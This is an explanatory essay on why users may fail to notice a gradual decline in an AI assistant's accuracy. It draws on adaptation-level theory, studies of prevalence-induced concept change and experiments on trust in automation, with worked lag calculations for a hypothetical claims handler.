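Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, also measures outcomes from a reference point. Its value curve is steeper for losses than for equal gains. As Aschersleben and Steiner describe it, the curve is also concave for gains and convex for losses, so each further gain adds less pleasure and each further loss adds less pain. The curve is therefore steepest at the reference point, whereas the curve in assimilation-contrast theory is flattest there.

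Suppose the handler is used to a 2% error rate, and the harm she feels is twice the square root of the number of percentage points above that (an invented formula with the right shape). A rise from 2% to 3% adds 2 units of harm, while a rise from 5% to 6% adds about 0.54. On this curve, a small decline in accuracy causes harm out of proportion to its size.

The two theories are easier to reconcile than their curves suggest, because prospect theory describes how much a loss matters to someone who is aware of it. The handler could feel nothing while the decline is too small to notice, then react sharply once she sees it. The orange juice data also give prospect theory little support. Only two of the eight brands had the diminishing response to price cuts that the theory predicts, and buyers showed no loss aversion for any brand.

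### From 2% to 3% errors

Suppose the handler has worked with a 2% error rate for a year, the rate rises to 3% overnight, and she sees every mistake. The three claims then lead to different predictions.

| Claim | Prediction | Result that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| The baseline feels neutral | She finds 3% somewhat poor, while a colleague used to 3% finds it normal | Both judge 3% alike |
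| People ignore small gaps | She expects no more mistakes than before, or checks no more letters, even after a careful count would have revealed the rise | Her estimate or her checking changes as soon as a careful count would justify it |
| The curve is flat near the baseline | The rise from 2% to 3% affects her less than a rise from 5% to 6% would, if she were still used to 2% | It affects her as much or more |

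We can't tell from the price studies whether one percentage point is a small gap, because that again depends on whether she thinks in mistakes or correct answers. Mistakes rise by 50%, far more than the 12% and 20% thresholds that Pauwels and colleagues estimated, but correct answers fall by about 1%, well below both thresholds.

A crossed adaptation experiment modelled on Keefe and colleagues' design could separate the claims. For some weeks, one group would work with an assistant that gets 2% of its answers wrong and another with one that gets 6% wrong, with every mistake marked. Both groups would then compare pairs of unlabelled 500-answer batches and say which batch was worse. Some pairs would contain exactly 10 and 15 mistakes (2% and 3%), and others exactly 30 and 35 (6% and 7%). Both groups should find the first kind of pair easier because the ratio is larger, so the informative comparison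 is between groups on the same pair. If adaptation flattens the curve, people used to 2% should be worse than the other group at telling 10 mistakes from 15, and better at telling 30 from 35. If adaptation sharpens discrimination, the results should be reversed.

The same participants could rate single batches, which would test whether a batch at their baseline error rate seems neutral to them. They could also choose how many answers to check in batches with error rates from 2% to 8%, which would show how their checking changes with the error rate. Varying the time each check takes would help to distinguish people who can't see a difference from people who see it but decide it isn't worth acting on.

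"Squeezed responsiveness" is defensible if it means that people often do nothing about a small departure from what they are used to, because they can't tell it from chance or because acting doesn't seem worth the effort. The stronger claim, that getting used to a level makes people less sensitive to changes around it, conflicts with most of the sensory evidence and with the largest of the price studies. The distinction matters for drift because a gap too small to act on at first becomes harder to miss if it lasts. The handler may reasonably disregard one extra mistake this week, but if the rate stays at 3% and she keeps comparing it with 2%, the evidence accumulates. She will miss the decline only if her baseline moves before she has seen enough mistakes to recognize it.

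## What a moving baseline does to slow change

Arithmetic partly determines whether a user's baseline moves fast enough to hide a decline. A running average trails a steady change by an amount that depends on how fast the change is and how slowly the average adjusts. The time constants and the noticing threshold in the calculations below are assumptions, not measurements of real users.

### How far behind the baseline runs

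In the running-average equation, the baseline moves a fixed fraction of the way towards current quality in each period. Smooth changes are easier to model if the baseline moves continuously. If g is the gap between the current error rate and the baseline, in percentage points, and T is the time constant, in months, the baseline rises by g/T points a month. For example, with a gap of one point and a time constant of two months, it rises at half a point a month.

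Now let the error rate rise by d points a month. The rise widens the gap by d, while the baseline's own movement narrows it by g/T:

change in g per month = d − g/T

The gap starts at zero, so at first it grows by the full d. As it widens, the baseline speeds up. When the gap reaches dT, the baseline is rising as fast as the error rate, and the gap can grow no further. After t months it is

g(t) = dT(1 − e^(−t/T))

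This covers 63% of the distance to dT after one time constant and 95% after three. A step is simpler. If the error rate jumps by D points and stays there, the gap starts at D and shrinks:

g(t) = D · e^(−t/T)

The handler's assistant gets worse by one point a month, so d is 1. We assume she notices a change once the gap reaches three points. The table compares a gradual six-point decline at this rate with a sudden decline of the same size.

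| Time constant | Ramp: gap after six months | Ramp: when she notices | Step: how long the gap stays above three points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.9 points | Never | 1.4 months |
| 6 months | 3.8 points | After 4.2 months | 4.2 months |
| 12 months | 4.7 points | After 3.5 months | 8.3 months |
| Baseline never moves | 6 points | After 3 months | As long as the fault lasts |

With a time constant of two months, the gap between the steadily rising error rate and her baseline never exceeds two points, which is too small for her to notice. According to the model, she would notice nothing in June, or even years later when the assistant was getting half of its answers wrong. That is hard to believe, and it shows how much the model leaves out. With a time constant of six months, she notices in early May, when the error rate is a little over 6% and her baseline is a little over 3%.

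A user would always notice a sudden jump in the error rate at once, but it would stand out less as she got used to the new rate. If the rate jumps from 2% to 8% at the end of March and her time constant is two months, the gap between the actual rate and the rate she is used to falls below three percentage points in the second week of May. If she was too busy to complain in April, she may no longer see much reason to by then.

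The model therefore implies that a decline that goes on indefinitely stays hidden if dT is below the threshold. For a user with a time constant of two months, that means any decline slower than 1.5 points a month. Whether she notices a decline of fixed size depends on how long it takes. She would miss a six-point rise in the error rate spread over more than about 3.2 months and notice one that happened faster. She can also miss a series of small, sudden steps. If the error rate rises by one point overnight at the start of each month for six months, the gap peaks at 2.4 points just after the last step, which is still below the threshold.

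Chance alone does not explain why she missed the decline. A colleague who knew the rate had been 2% and checked a complete tally once in mid-March would have had a better than 80% chance of recognising the decline, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The difference is that he compares the assistant with its performance in January, while she compares it with a blend of recent months.

The result also depends on measuring the gap in percentage points. If the handler responds to ratios, as Helson's law suggests, the drift is easiest to notice in mid-March, when the error rate is about 46% above her two-month baseline. By the end of June, the error rate is only 31% above the baseline. A user who responds to ratios and has missed the decline by spring becomes less likely to notice it each month, even though the gap in points is still growing.

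A more serious objection is that the model lets people average but not extrapolate. On a ramp, the assistant is worse than the baseline month after month. A user who notices that "it seems to get a bit worse every month" can add the trend to her estimate, and her expectation need not lag at all. The derivation applies only to a user who keeps a rough sense of how good the assistant has been lately and doesn't extrapolate from it.

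### What she expects and what she will tolerate

The meaning of the gap depends on what the baseline is. If the baseline is the quality the handler expects, the gap is her over-trust, and fast updating is good because it keeps her belief close to the truth. If the baseline is the standard she will accept, fast updating makes her tolerate the higher error rate sooner, which hides the decline or at least removes her reason to object to it.

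The hypothesis needs separate variables for expected quality and the acceptance standard, because using a single baseline for both creates the tension between lasting over-trust and an unnoticed decline. Let expected quality (the error rate the handler believes in) follow the actual error rate with time constant T₁, and let the acceptance standard (the error rate she tolerates) follow expected quality with time constant T₂. The standard follows her belief because she can hardly get used to mistakes she doesn't know about. If the actual error rate keeps rising at a constant rate d, her over-trust tends to dT₁, and the shortfall she is aware of (the believed error rate minus the tolerated one) tends to dT₂.

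The next table gives the values at the end of June if both variables were at 2% in January. "Fast" means a time constant of half a month, and "slow" means one of six months.

| Expected quality | Acceptance standard | Error rate she believes in | Error rate she tolerates | Over-trust | Shortfall she is aware of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Slow | 7.5% | 3.9% | 0.5 points | 3.6 points |
| Fast | Fast | 7.5% | 7.0% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
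| Slow | Fast | 4.2% | 3.9% | 3.8 points | 0.3 points |
| Slow | Slow | 4.2% | 2.6% | 3.8 points | 1.6 points |

A user who objects when the shortfall reaches three points will do so by the end of June only if she learns quickly and changes her standard slowly. A user who does both quickly knows almost exactly how bad the assistant has become but has stopped minding. If the decline continued, a user who does both slowly would object after about ten months, when 12% of the answers would be wrong.

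A monthly report of the true error rate would help a user whose estimate and standard both change slowly, since it would show her how far the rate had risen above what she tolerates. It does not help a user who already believes the rate is 7.5% and tolerates 7%, because she needs a limit that she wrote down in January.

Marketing researchers have a theory about the first of these variables. In 1980 Richard Oliver proposed what is now called expectation-disconfirmation theory, in which a customer's satisfaction depends on what she expected and on how much better or worse the product turned out to be. Oliver drew on Helson: the expectation serves as the adaptation level, and the surprise, which the theory calls disconfirmation, moves satisfaction up or down from there. In its simplest form,

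satisfaction = a · expected quality + b · disconfirmation

with a and b both positive. Applied to the handler, the theory predicts only a small, steady disappointment during the ramp, because her expectation trails a little way behind the facts. Once the error rate levels off at 8% and she has come to expect 8%, the disappointment disappears. But her satisfaction doesn't return to its January level, because expected quality enters the formula in its own right and she now expects less. For her to be as content as before, a would have to be zero, or her idea of acceptable quality would have to move as well. Expectation-disconfirmation theory has no separate term for that.

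In a survey, asking the handler to predict the number of mistakes in the next 100 summaries measures only her expectation. To measure her standard, researchers should also ask how many mistakes would make her want a different assistant. The question "Is it worse than you are used to?" mixes the two.

### When blue dots become rare

Experimental evidence suggests that standards move with recent experience, although it concerns the standard for a single item rather than for a rate. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots in colours between purple and blue, one at a time for half a second each, and asked whether each dot was blue. For one group, half of the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the other, that share stayed at 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in stages to 6% by dot 351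 and remained there. As blue dots became rarer, the second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while the first group's judgments did not change.

The shift can be large. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with 60 younger and 60 older adults. As blue dots became rarer, younger adults went from calling a dot about a third of the way from purple to blue "blue" 19% of the time in the first 200 trials to 73% in the last 200. Among older adults, the figure rose from 30% to 58%. The change was mostly in the middle of the color range, because there was never much doubt about the dots at the ends.

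Levari and colleagues tried several ways of stopping the shift. Telling people that blue dots would become less common did not prevent it, and neither did asking them to judge the same colour the same way throughout. A $10 bonus for the five most consistent participants weakened the shift but did not remove it. The effect also appeared in more complex judgments. As threatening faces became rarer, 48 students judged more neutral-looking faces to be threats. Another 84 students played members of an ethics board and read 240 research proposals. When the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

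Replications using judgements other than colour are weaker. Devine and colleagues found the effect for research proposals in younger adults but no reliable effect in older ones. In *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024) asked 138 students whether statements such as "A person has few social contacts and tends to withdraw" described a mental illness. The students' concept widened as clear cases became rarer, but the effect was small and the experiment had only about a 65% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

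In one experiment, Levari and colleagues cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 6% gradually for some students and abruptly for others, and the two groups' final judgments did not differ reliably. This does not contradict the lag formula, because the gradual fall ended at dot 350 and the comparison used dots 600 to 800. A baseline with a time constant of, say, 50 dots would have caught up in both groups long before then. To find out whether people notice a ramp less than a step, the researchers would have had to ask the students during the change whether they noticed it.

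It is also unclear whether a running average produces the shift. Devine and colleagues fitted a model by the psychologist Robert Wilson that includes something very similar, a sum of past stimuli that gives older ones less and less weight. In this model, people tend to judge a dot as unlike those they have recently seen, but they also tend to repeat their recent answers, which works against the shift. Older adults repeated their answers more. Parducci's range-frequency theory instead explains the shift by rank. When most dots are purple, a dot in the middle of the range ranks among the bluest. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe a later experiment by Levari that supports Parducci's theory. Extending the range of the rarer category, so that ambiguous items kept their relative position, reduced or eliminated the effect.

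*The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports a task in which people judged how similar colours were without naming any category. Their judgments also depended on whether the two kinds of colour were equally common or one made up 90% of the set. This is evidence against the explanation Stevens would have suspected, that only the use of the word "blue" had changed.

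### An assistant that improves

These experiments suggest that what the handler counts as an error can shift, as can the error rate she believes the assistant has and the rate she tolerates. Suppose the assistant improves from 8% serious mistakes to 2%. Both before and after, another 10% of its answers have milder faults, such as a stilted sentence or a detail in the wrong paragraph. If she treats the mild faults as Devine's younger adults treated the purplish dot, she counts 19% of them as errors at first and 73% later. Serious mistakes have then fallen by three quarters, but her count of errors per 100 answers has only fallen from about 9.9 to 9.3.

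If a user's idea of an error widened as the assistant improved, her trust would be too low. Her trust would also be too low if her expectations lagged behind the improvement, but that lag would close after a few time constants. A wider idea of error could keep her error count high for as long as serious mistakes remain rare.

The same figures in reverse order describe an assistant that gets worse. Levari and colleagues reversed the original experiment with 22 students, raising the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%, and the students became less likely to call dots of intermediate color blue. As serious mistakes became more common, a handler who behaved like this would stop counting stilted sentences, so her total would rise only from 9.3 to 9.9 while serious mistakes quadrupled. She could guard against this by counting only indisputable mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis or date of surgery.

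This example probably exaggerates the effect. Blue dots went from half of all dots to almost none, but the assistant's serious mistakes are uncommon even at 8%, so the context changes much less. The dots also followed one another within about a second. As Devine and colleagues point out, people often make real judgments hours, days or months apart, and the effect in the original experiments was smallest for the research proposals, which took longest to judge.

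The effect can reverse when people learn whether their answers were right. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, had 51 people judge blue and purple dots with and without feedback after each answer. The share of blue dots fell abruptly from 50% to 10%. People called more of the ambiguous dots blue without feedback, as in the original experiments, but fewer with it. The suggested explanation is that people without feedback notice they are saying "not blue" more often, suspect they have become too strict, and correct for it, while people with feedback see that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and become more cautious about calling a dot blue.

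The order of the two conditions also mattered. In a second experiment, which used rounded and bumpy shapes instead of colours, people who had just worked with feedback did not widen their category when the feedback stopped. They seem to have kept the stricter standard they had learned from it. A few weeks in which a colleague checks every answer and tells the handler the result might therefore steady her standard for some time afterwards, though the experiments did not test whether the effect lasts beyond a single session.

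Feedback is only part of the difference, because some tasks have clearer right answers than others. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked novices and medical professionals to identify abnormal blood cells as the share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20%. Both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal when they received feedback, but their standards changed little or not at all without it. Reviewing earlier work, Lyu and colleagues conclude that the widening of a category is weaker and less consistent when people have a clearer standard. Expertise may also matter. In *Hip fracture or not?*, novices were more willing to report a fracture when fractures were rare, while experts were more willing when fractures were common, although the difference between the groups was barely statistically significant.

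Checking a letter for mistakes may be more like searching a suitcase for a knife than sorting colours, because the handler has to find the wrong date among many right ones. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The average shift in the evidence they needed was large (1.8 standard deviations), and it was larger in studies with feedback after every trial. Small studies tended to find the biggest effects, so the true average may be lower.

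If this pattern holds for assistants, it works against the hypothesis. As mistakes became more common, a handler who checks letters would become more willing to report them, and the decline would look steeper than it is. As the assistant improved, she would miss more of the remaining mistakes and overestimate the improvement. However, the studies compared conditions at least 25 percentage points apart, so they provide little evidence about a change from 2% to 8%. The narrowing of standards that would hide a decline is most plausible for matters of taste and degree, such as whether a summary is clear enough, where nobody tells the handler that she was wrong.

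### How many years of weather count as normal

The experiments with dots and blood cells show that a standard can move within an hour. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) looked for a baseline that moves over years. They used 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted the posts that mentioned weather and compared the temperature with the 1981 to 1990 average for that place and week of the year. Some places and seasons had warmed or cooled much more than others since then, so the researchers could test whether people remarked less on unusual temperatures that they had experienced before. They controlled for rain, humidity, cloud, season and the number of Twitter users.

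People posted more about the weather when it was unusually cold for an already cold time of year. But when a county had experienced the same cold anomaly for more than five years in a row, it no longer drew extra comment. Moore and colleagues used the fading to estimate the baseline itself:

baseline this year = w₂ · (temperature 2 years ago) + … + w₈ · (temperature 8 years ago)

The weights w add up to one and reflect how strongly each past year's weather reduces comment on the present year's. Weather from two to four years ago had the most influence. This is a moving average, as expected from Helson's approach, but it differs from the lag formula's simple running average, which gives last year the most weight.

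On a long, steady ramp, any weighted average lags by the speed of the change multiplied by the average age of the experiences in it, so the difference in shape matters only if it changes that average age. For the simple running average, the average age is T. If temperatures rose by 0.05°C a year and the average experience in the baseline were four years old, people would find the weather 0.2°C warmer than normal, however hot it had become. Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to 40 simulations of the 21st century with high emissions. Despite the large total warming, temperatures were below the moving baseline in 26% of years on average.

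The handler's case is similar. With a time constant of two months, her baseline at the end of June is 6.1 wrong answers per 100, while the true average is 8. Her weekly counts vary so much that about three weeks in ten would have six mistakes or fewer and look slightly better than normal to her.

Moore and colleagues also scored the positive and negative language in posts that did not mention the weather, a closer measure of how people felt. Extreme cold, and extreme heat in humid conditions, made this language more negative, and they found no sign that the effect wore off, even after five to ten years of exposure. People's expectations had shifted and they had stopped remarking on the temperatures, but they apparently still suffered from them. An AI provider that counted complaints could therefore misread a fall in them, which might mean only that users had come to expect wrong answers.

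This comparison has several limits. The data describe counties, so the results may not hold for individuals. The estimates for hot weather were less precise than those for cold, and became much less precise when the researchers included dry places. Moore and colleagues also expect people to normalise storms, floods and other acute events less readily than average temperatures, and a single disastrous letter to a claimant may be more like an acute event. Unlike a county with its climate, a user who is unhappy with an assistant can often switch to another one.

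The baseline of two to eight years in the weather data doesn't translate directly into a time constant for AI assistants. Each week of the year comes round only once a year, so five years give a person only five encounters with it. If baselines move with the number of encounters, the handler's could move within a morning, since she could use the assistant five times by then. If they move with calendar time, at anything like the pace of the weather data, six months would be too short for her baseline to move at all. In June she would still be comparing the assistant with how it performed in January, and on the assumptions used here she would notice the decline after three months.

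## How trust moves in experiments when reliability changes

People's baselines for colour and weather can shift, but trust in a machine may behave differently. Engineering psychologists have studied this trust since the early 1990s, usually by asking people how much they trust an automatic system after each of several dozen short tasks, or trials.

In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant. Each operator managed two pumps and a heater, and could leave any of them on automatic or control it by hand. The operators completed 60 trials over three days, the first ten for training, and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, trust rose slowly while the pumps worked and dropped sharply after faults at trials 26 and 40. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024) write in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of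 Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* that a pump failed for a single trial on one day and for every trial on another, so the operators met both a passing fault and a lasting one. Lee (1992) reports in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* that both kinds of fault affected trust over several trials.

### An equation with a memory

Lee and Moray described these changes with an equation in which trust depends partly on what it was one trial earlier. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, give it in this form:

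Trust(t) = φ₁·Trust(t−1) + A₁·P(t) + A₁φ₂·P(t−1) + A₂·F(t) + A₂φ₃·F(t−1) + noise

P(t) is the plant's performance in trial t, measured as output divided by input, and F(t) records a fault. A₁ and A₂ are the weights on performance and faults, and the three φs control how much carries over from the previous trial.

Leaving out the faults and the previous trial's performance, and setting A₁ to 1 − φ₁, turns this equation into the simple running average.

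Helson's average has no equivalent of the fault terms. Suppose a fault lowers trust by two points on the ten-point scale in the trial where it occurs, with φ₁ at 0.5 and φ₃ at zero. Trust is then one point lower in the next trial and half a point lower in the one after, in addition to any drop caused by the lost juice. Two operators with the same average output can therefore end up with different trust because one of them has seen a pump break.

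The term for the previous trial's performance can cancel the effect of past trust. If φ₂ equals −φ₁, trust follows performance without delay. Whether trust lags therefore depends on the fitted values, not merely on the equation including past trust. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues also object that Lee and Moray did not explain why the influences should simply add up or test whether they do, and that the equation may not apply beyond their experiment.

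Gao and Lee (2006) modelled trust with two running averages in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*. In each trial, the operator's belief about the automation's capability moves a fraction 1/b of the way towards the true value, and her trust moves a fraction s of the way towards her belief. A low b represents an interface that makes the automation's condition easy to perceive. Gao and Lee took s = 0.5 from the earlier juice plant study. They set b to 2 for operators who heard sounds linked to the state of the plant, and to 10 for operators who heard unrelated noise.

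When the machine steadily gets worse, the two lags add up to b + 1 trials in this model. Trust would lag by three trials (12 minutes) with the informative sound and eleven trials (44 minutes) with the noise, since each trial lasted four minutes.

The data came from 24 people running a version of the juice plant. On two of the days, after six trials without faults, a fault appeared in either the automatic or the manual control and grew over ten trials. This is one of the few experiments with a gradual decline in reliability. As the automatic fault grew, more and more operators switched to manual control.

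However, the fit barely distinguishes a short lag from none, although it is evidence against a lag of a hundred trials. For people who heard the informative sound and experienced the manual faults first, the model accounted for 79% of the variation in their use of automatic control. With s = 1, which removes trust's own lag, it accounted for 77%. With b = 1, which represents a perfectly clear interface, it accounted for 80%, but Gao and Lee ruled that value out because the plant's interface was not perfectly clear. With b = 100, which makes belief change very slowly, it accounted for only 35%.

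A threshold made much more difference. Operators nearly always used automatic control for a whole trial or not at all. To reproduce this, Gao and Lee had the simulated operator switch only when the difference between trust in the automation and confidence in manual control passed a minimum size. Without that minimum, the fit fell to 6%. Reliance therefore has an insensitive zone, in which it stays the same even if trust changes. The claims handler's trust could fall for weeks before she changed how she works, and a log of the answers she accepted would then show a sudden drop even though her trust had declined slowly.

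### Why a failure costs more than a success gains

Yang and colleagues list three regularities in how trust changes from one moment to the next. Continuity means trust at one moment depends on trust the moment before. Negativity bias means a failure changes trust more than a success does. Stabilisation means an average person's trust settles as she keeps using the same system.

Their own experiment tested the second of these with 75 people and 40 trials. In each trial, participants chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received a recommendation from an automated aid and made a final choice. They then learned whether that choice was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0.

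An ordinary running average would produce almost the same numbers. In such an average, a correct recommendation might score 100 and a wrong one 0, with trust moving 5% of the way towards each new score. Starting from 75, trust would rise 1.25 points after a success and fall 3.75 after a failure, because 75 is closer to 100 than to 0. Larger drops after failures are therefore weak evidence that people give failures extra weight.

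The level at which trust settles is a better test. If successes and failures count equally, trust should settle near the aid's reliability. After the 40th trial, average trust was about 57 for the 70% aid, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. All three are too low for equal weights and would fit a failure counting roughly 1.4 to 2 times as much as a success. But this calculation assumes that trust had settled by then and that a rating of 74 means "right 74% of the time", although the scale was not worded that way.

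Trust also depended on the consequences of a mistake. When people had first chosen the right picture, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by 5.0 points if it led to a wrong final answer, but by 3.7 if they stuck with their choice. A correct recommendation also raised trust more when their first choice had been wrong. A handler who catches a false date before the letter goes out may thus lose less trust than one who hears about it from an angry claimant, although the assistant made the same mistake and its average error rate is the same in both cases.

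### Trust as a tally

A model by Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, incorporates all three regularities. It represents a person's trust by a Beta distribution, a probability curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Predicted trust is the mean of that curve:

trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount wˢ to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount wᶠ to β. The starting values of α and β represent the person's attitude before using the system. In the following run, which uses invented numbers, α starts at 8 and β at 2, each success adds 1 to α, and each failure adds 2 to β.

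| Event | α | β | Trust | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 2 | 0.80 | |
| Success | 9 | 2 | 0.82 | +0.02 |
| Success | 10 | 2 | 0.83 | +0.02 |
| Failure | 10 | 4 | 0.71 | −0.12 |
| Success | 11 | 4 | 0.73 | +0.02 |
| After 100 trials, 80 of them successes | 88 | 42 | 0.68 | |
| Failure | 88 | 44 | 0.67 | −0.01 |

The first failure lowers trust by twelve points on a 100-point scale, but the same failure after a hundred trials lowers it by only one. A simple running average can't reproduce this difference because it gives the newest trial the same weight regardless of how many trials came before.

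If the system's reliability r never changes, trust settles at

r·wˢ / (r·wˢ + (1 − r)·wᶠ)

For a system that is right 80% of the time, trust settles at 0.80 if successes and failures count equally, but at 0.67 with the weights used here. Unequal weights therefore make trust settle at a level different from the average reliability the person has experienced.

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who each completed 100 trials with four simulated surveillance drones. Most participants gave failures more weight than successes. The model's typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's equation that used only the drones' performance. These were short-range forecasts, since the model received each person's actual trust rating every ten trials. With a rating only every 25 trials, the error rose to 0.085.

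The drones' reliability stayed constant for each person, as the model assumes, so it makes sense for updates to shrink, because the hundredth observation adds little to the other 99. When quality drifts, shrinking updates make trust slow to adjust. Suppose the handler starts with no opinion and gives every answer equal weight. After a year at a 2% error rate, the rate jumps to 8%. A month later she would estimate it at about 2.5%, whereas a running average with a time constant of two months would already have reached 4.4%. She would need more than 20 months at the new rate to close 63% of the gap, or more than 40 if the 2% period had lasted two years. Her estimate has no fixed time constant, and it adjusts more slowly after a longer record of good service.

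Giving failures extra weight lowers trust, which counteracts the lag. On the original ramp from 2% to 8% over six months, a handler who counts every answer equally would estimate the error rate at 5% at the end of June, three points too low, and would trust the assistant too much. If she counts each failure double, she would act as if the rate were 9.5% and trust the assistant slightly too little. She would also have been too pessimistic in January, acting as if the rate were 3.9% when it was 2%. Whether a slow decline in reliability leads to over-trust may therefore depend less on the lag than on how heavily she counts failures.

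### Users who don't follow the average

Guo and Yang also grouped their participants by how well the model predicted their trust and how high that trust was. Most participants, whom they call Bayesian decision makers, behaved roughly as the model predicted. The trust of a second group, the oscillators, fluctuated strongly, while that of a third, the disbelievers, was constantly low. Four of the 39 participants reported very low trust almost throughout, whatever the drones did.

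In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*, Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021) used a different task and found groups of "confident" and "skeptical" users. People watched a recorded drive in which a simulated car approached ten intersections, usually braking smoothly but sometimes braking hard and late. They rated their trust after each intersection. The analysis used 138 people whose drives continued after the car braked late. Confident users started with more trust than skeptical users, lost it more slowly and had more trust during the recovery.

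Across both types, the first late stop lowered trust more than the ones that followed, and trust recovered more slowly than it had first grown. A simple running average wrongly predicts that each smooth stop should raise trust more after a failure than before, because trust then has more room to rise. Updates that shrink over time could explain both findings.

These differences make group averages hard to interpret. Suppose ten handlers each rate their trust at 90 until they notice a serious mistake, then drop to 40 at once and stay there. If a different handler notices a mistake each week for ten weeks, the average falls by five points a week. A manager looking at that curve would see slow adaptation, even though each handler's trust fell all at once.

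One person may also hold several levels of trust at once. Dekarske and colleagues had 80 people search a grid with automated searchers, whose colour indicated whether they reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the targets they found. In the group whose searchers changed in capability from trial to trial, a model that included the effects of earlier trials predicted trust better than one that didn't. That model combined people's opinions of each colour with a process shared across the colours. Similarly, each hand seemed to have its own neutral point in the weight-lifting experiment.

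### When good chess advice turns bad

To study how quickly trust follows a change in quality, Chong and colleagues (2022) had 100 people each make 30 chess decisions with advice from an AI. For one group, 80% of the advice was good in the first 20 trials and 20% was good afterwards. The other group started at 20% and switched to 80%.

Liu (2026) reanalysed the data in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*. In the group whose advice got worse, the share of good final moves was .696 in trials 11–20, fell to .208 in trials 21–25, and rose to .328 in trials 26–30. The players' first choices, made before they saw the advice, showed no comparable disruption, so the disruption arose when they took the AI's advice into account.

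After the switch, a player who accepted every suggestion would expect about .20, which is very close to what the group achieved in the first five trials. A player who could see which suggestions were bad and kept careful track would have noticed the change almost immediately. The chance that two or fewer of five suggestions will be good is only 6% when advice is good 80% of the time, but 94% when it is good 20% of the time. The group still did badly in the next five trials, so the players seem to have adjusted more slowly than the evidence allowed.

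However, Liu's figures measure performance, and trust may have fallen faster. A player who had completely stopped trusting the AI could still play only as well as she could on her own. This also makes another of Liu's results harder to interpret. Among 48 people in this group with an adequate score before the switch, only four regained at least 90% of their earlier performance by the end. The rest may have kept trusting bad advice, or they may have been weak players who no longer had good advice to follow.

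Kaneko and Yamada (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation*, compared ways of forecasting over-trust when an AI suddenly gets worse. In one data set, 194 people looked for potholes using a drone's image recognition, which got worse after the 15th of 30 checkpoints. A simple autoregressive model, which predicts the next value from the last one, was right 59% of the time. Kaneko and Yamada's model, which also uses the AI's and the person's performance, was right 90% of the time. In a driving task where the AI got worse and then recovered, the simple model was right 83% of the time and theirs 98%.

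These results count against predicting trust from past trust alone, but they don't contradict Lee and Moray's equation, which includes performance as well. They are also partly about reliance, since Kaneko and Yamada counted people as over-trusting if they left the driving to an AI that was doing worse than a human would.

### When quality changes in small steps

*Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, by Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, reports the clearest experiment on slower change. Participants judged whether an image contained slightly more blue or more orange, with a recommendation from an automated aid. For 45 participants, the aid's reliability fell from 100% to 50% in ten-point steps, with 50 trials at each level. They rated their trust every ten trials. Trust rose slightly while the aid was perfect, then declined with a delay, much as a lagging average would.

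Another 53 people experienced the same reliability levels in the opposite order, and their trust also kept falling, even as the aid improved from 50% to 100% accuracy. A running average would not produce this pattern. It could fall at first if people began with more trust than the aid deserved, but it would have to rise once the aid was better than they believed. In a second experiment, however, 49 people began with an aid that was right 70% of the time, and their trust rose as the aid improved, then levelled off once it was perfect.

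A bad enough start may therefore stop people from updating at all, perhaps because they no longer pay attention to the recommendations. But these participants never learned which recommendations were right, which makes any improvement harder to see. Before much of the difference could have emerged, the people with the 70% aid even trusted it less than the others trusted the 50% aid. The group whose aid improved from 50% also became more accurate as the aid became more reliable, so they seem to have used advice they said they trusted less and less.

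Rittenberg and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment that suggests people notice a drop in reliability only when it is large enough. People used a perfect aid for 30 trials, and then aids with reliabilities of 90%, 80% and 70% in random order. Trust declined steadily only with the 70% aid. That could mean people overlooked the smaller drops in reliability, or that 30 trials were too few for three to six mistakes to affect their trust much.

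No experiment appears to have compared a gradual decline with a sudden one of the same size, although the whole hypothesis turns on that comparison. It would not be hard to set up. Two groups could use an aid that is right 90% of the time. For one group, its reliability would fall steadily to 70% between trials 100 and 300. For the other, it would drop to 70% at trial 200. By trial 300, both groups would have met about 50 mistakes, and both would be using an aid that is right 70% of the time. They would then estimate how many of the next 100 recommendations will be right. The two kinds of average predict different answers:

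| How people form the estimate | After a gradual decline | After a sudden decline |
|---|---|---|
| Running average that moves 5% of the way per trial | 72 | 70 |
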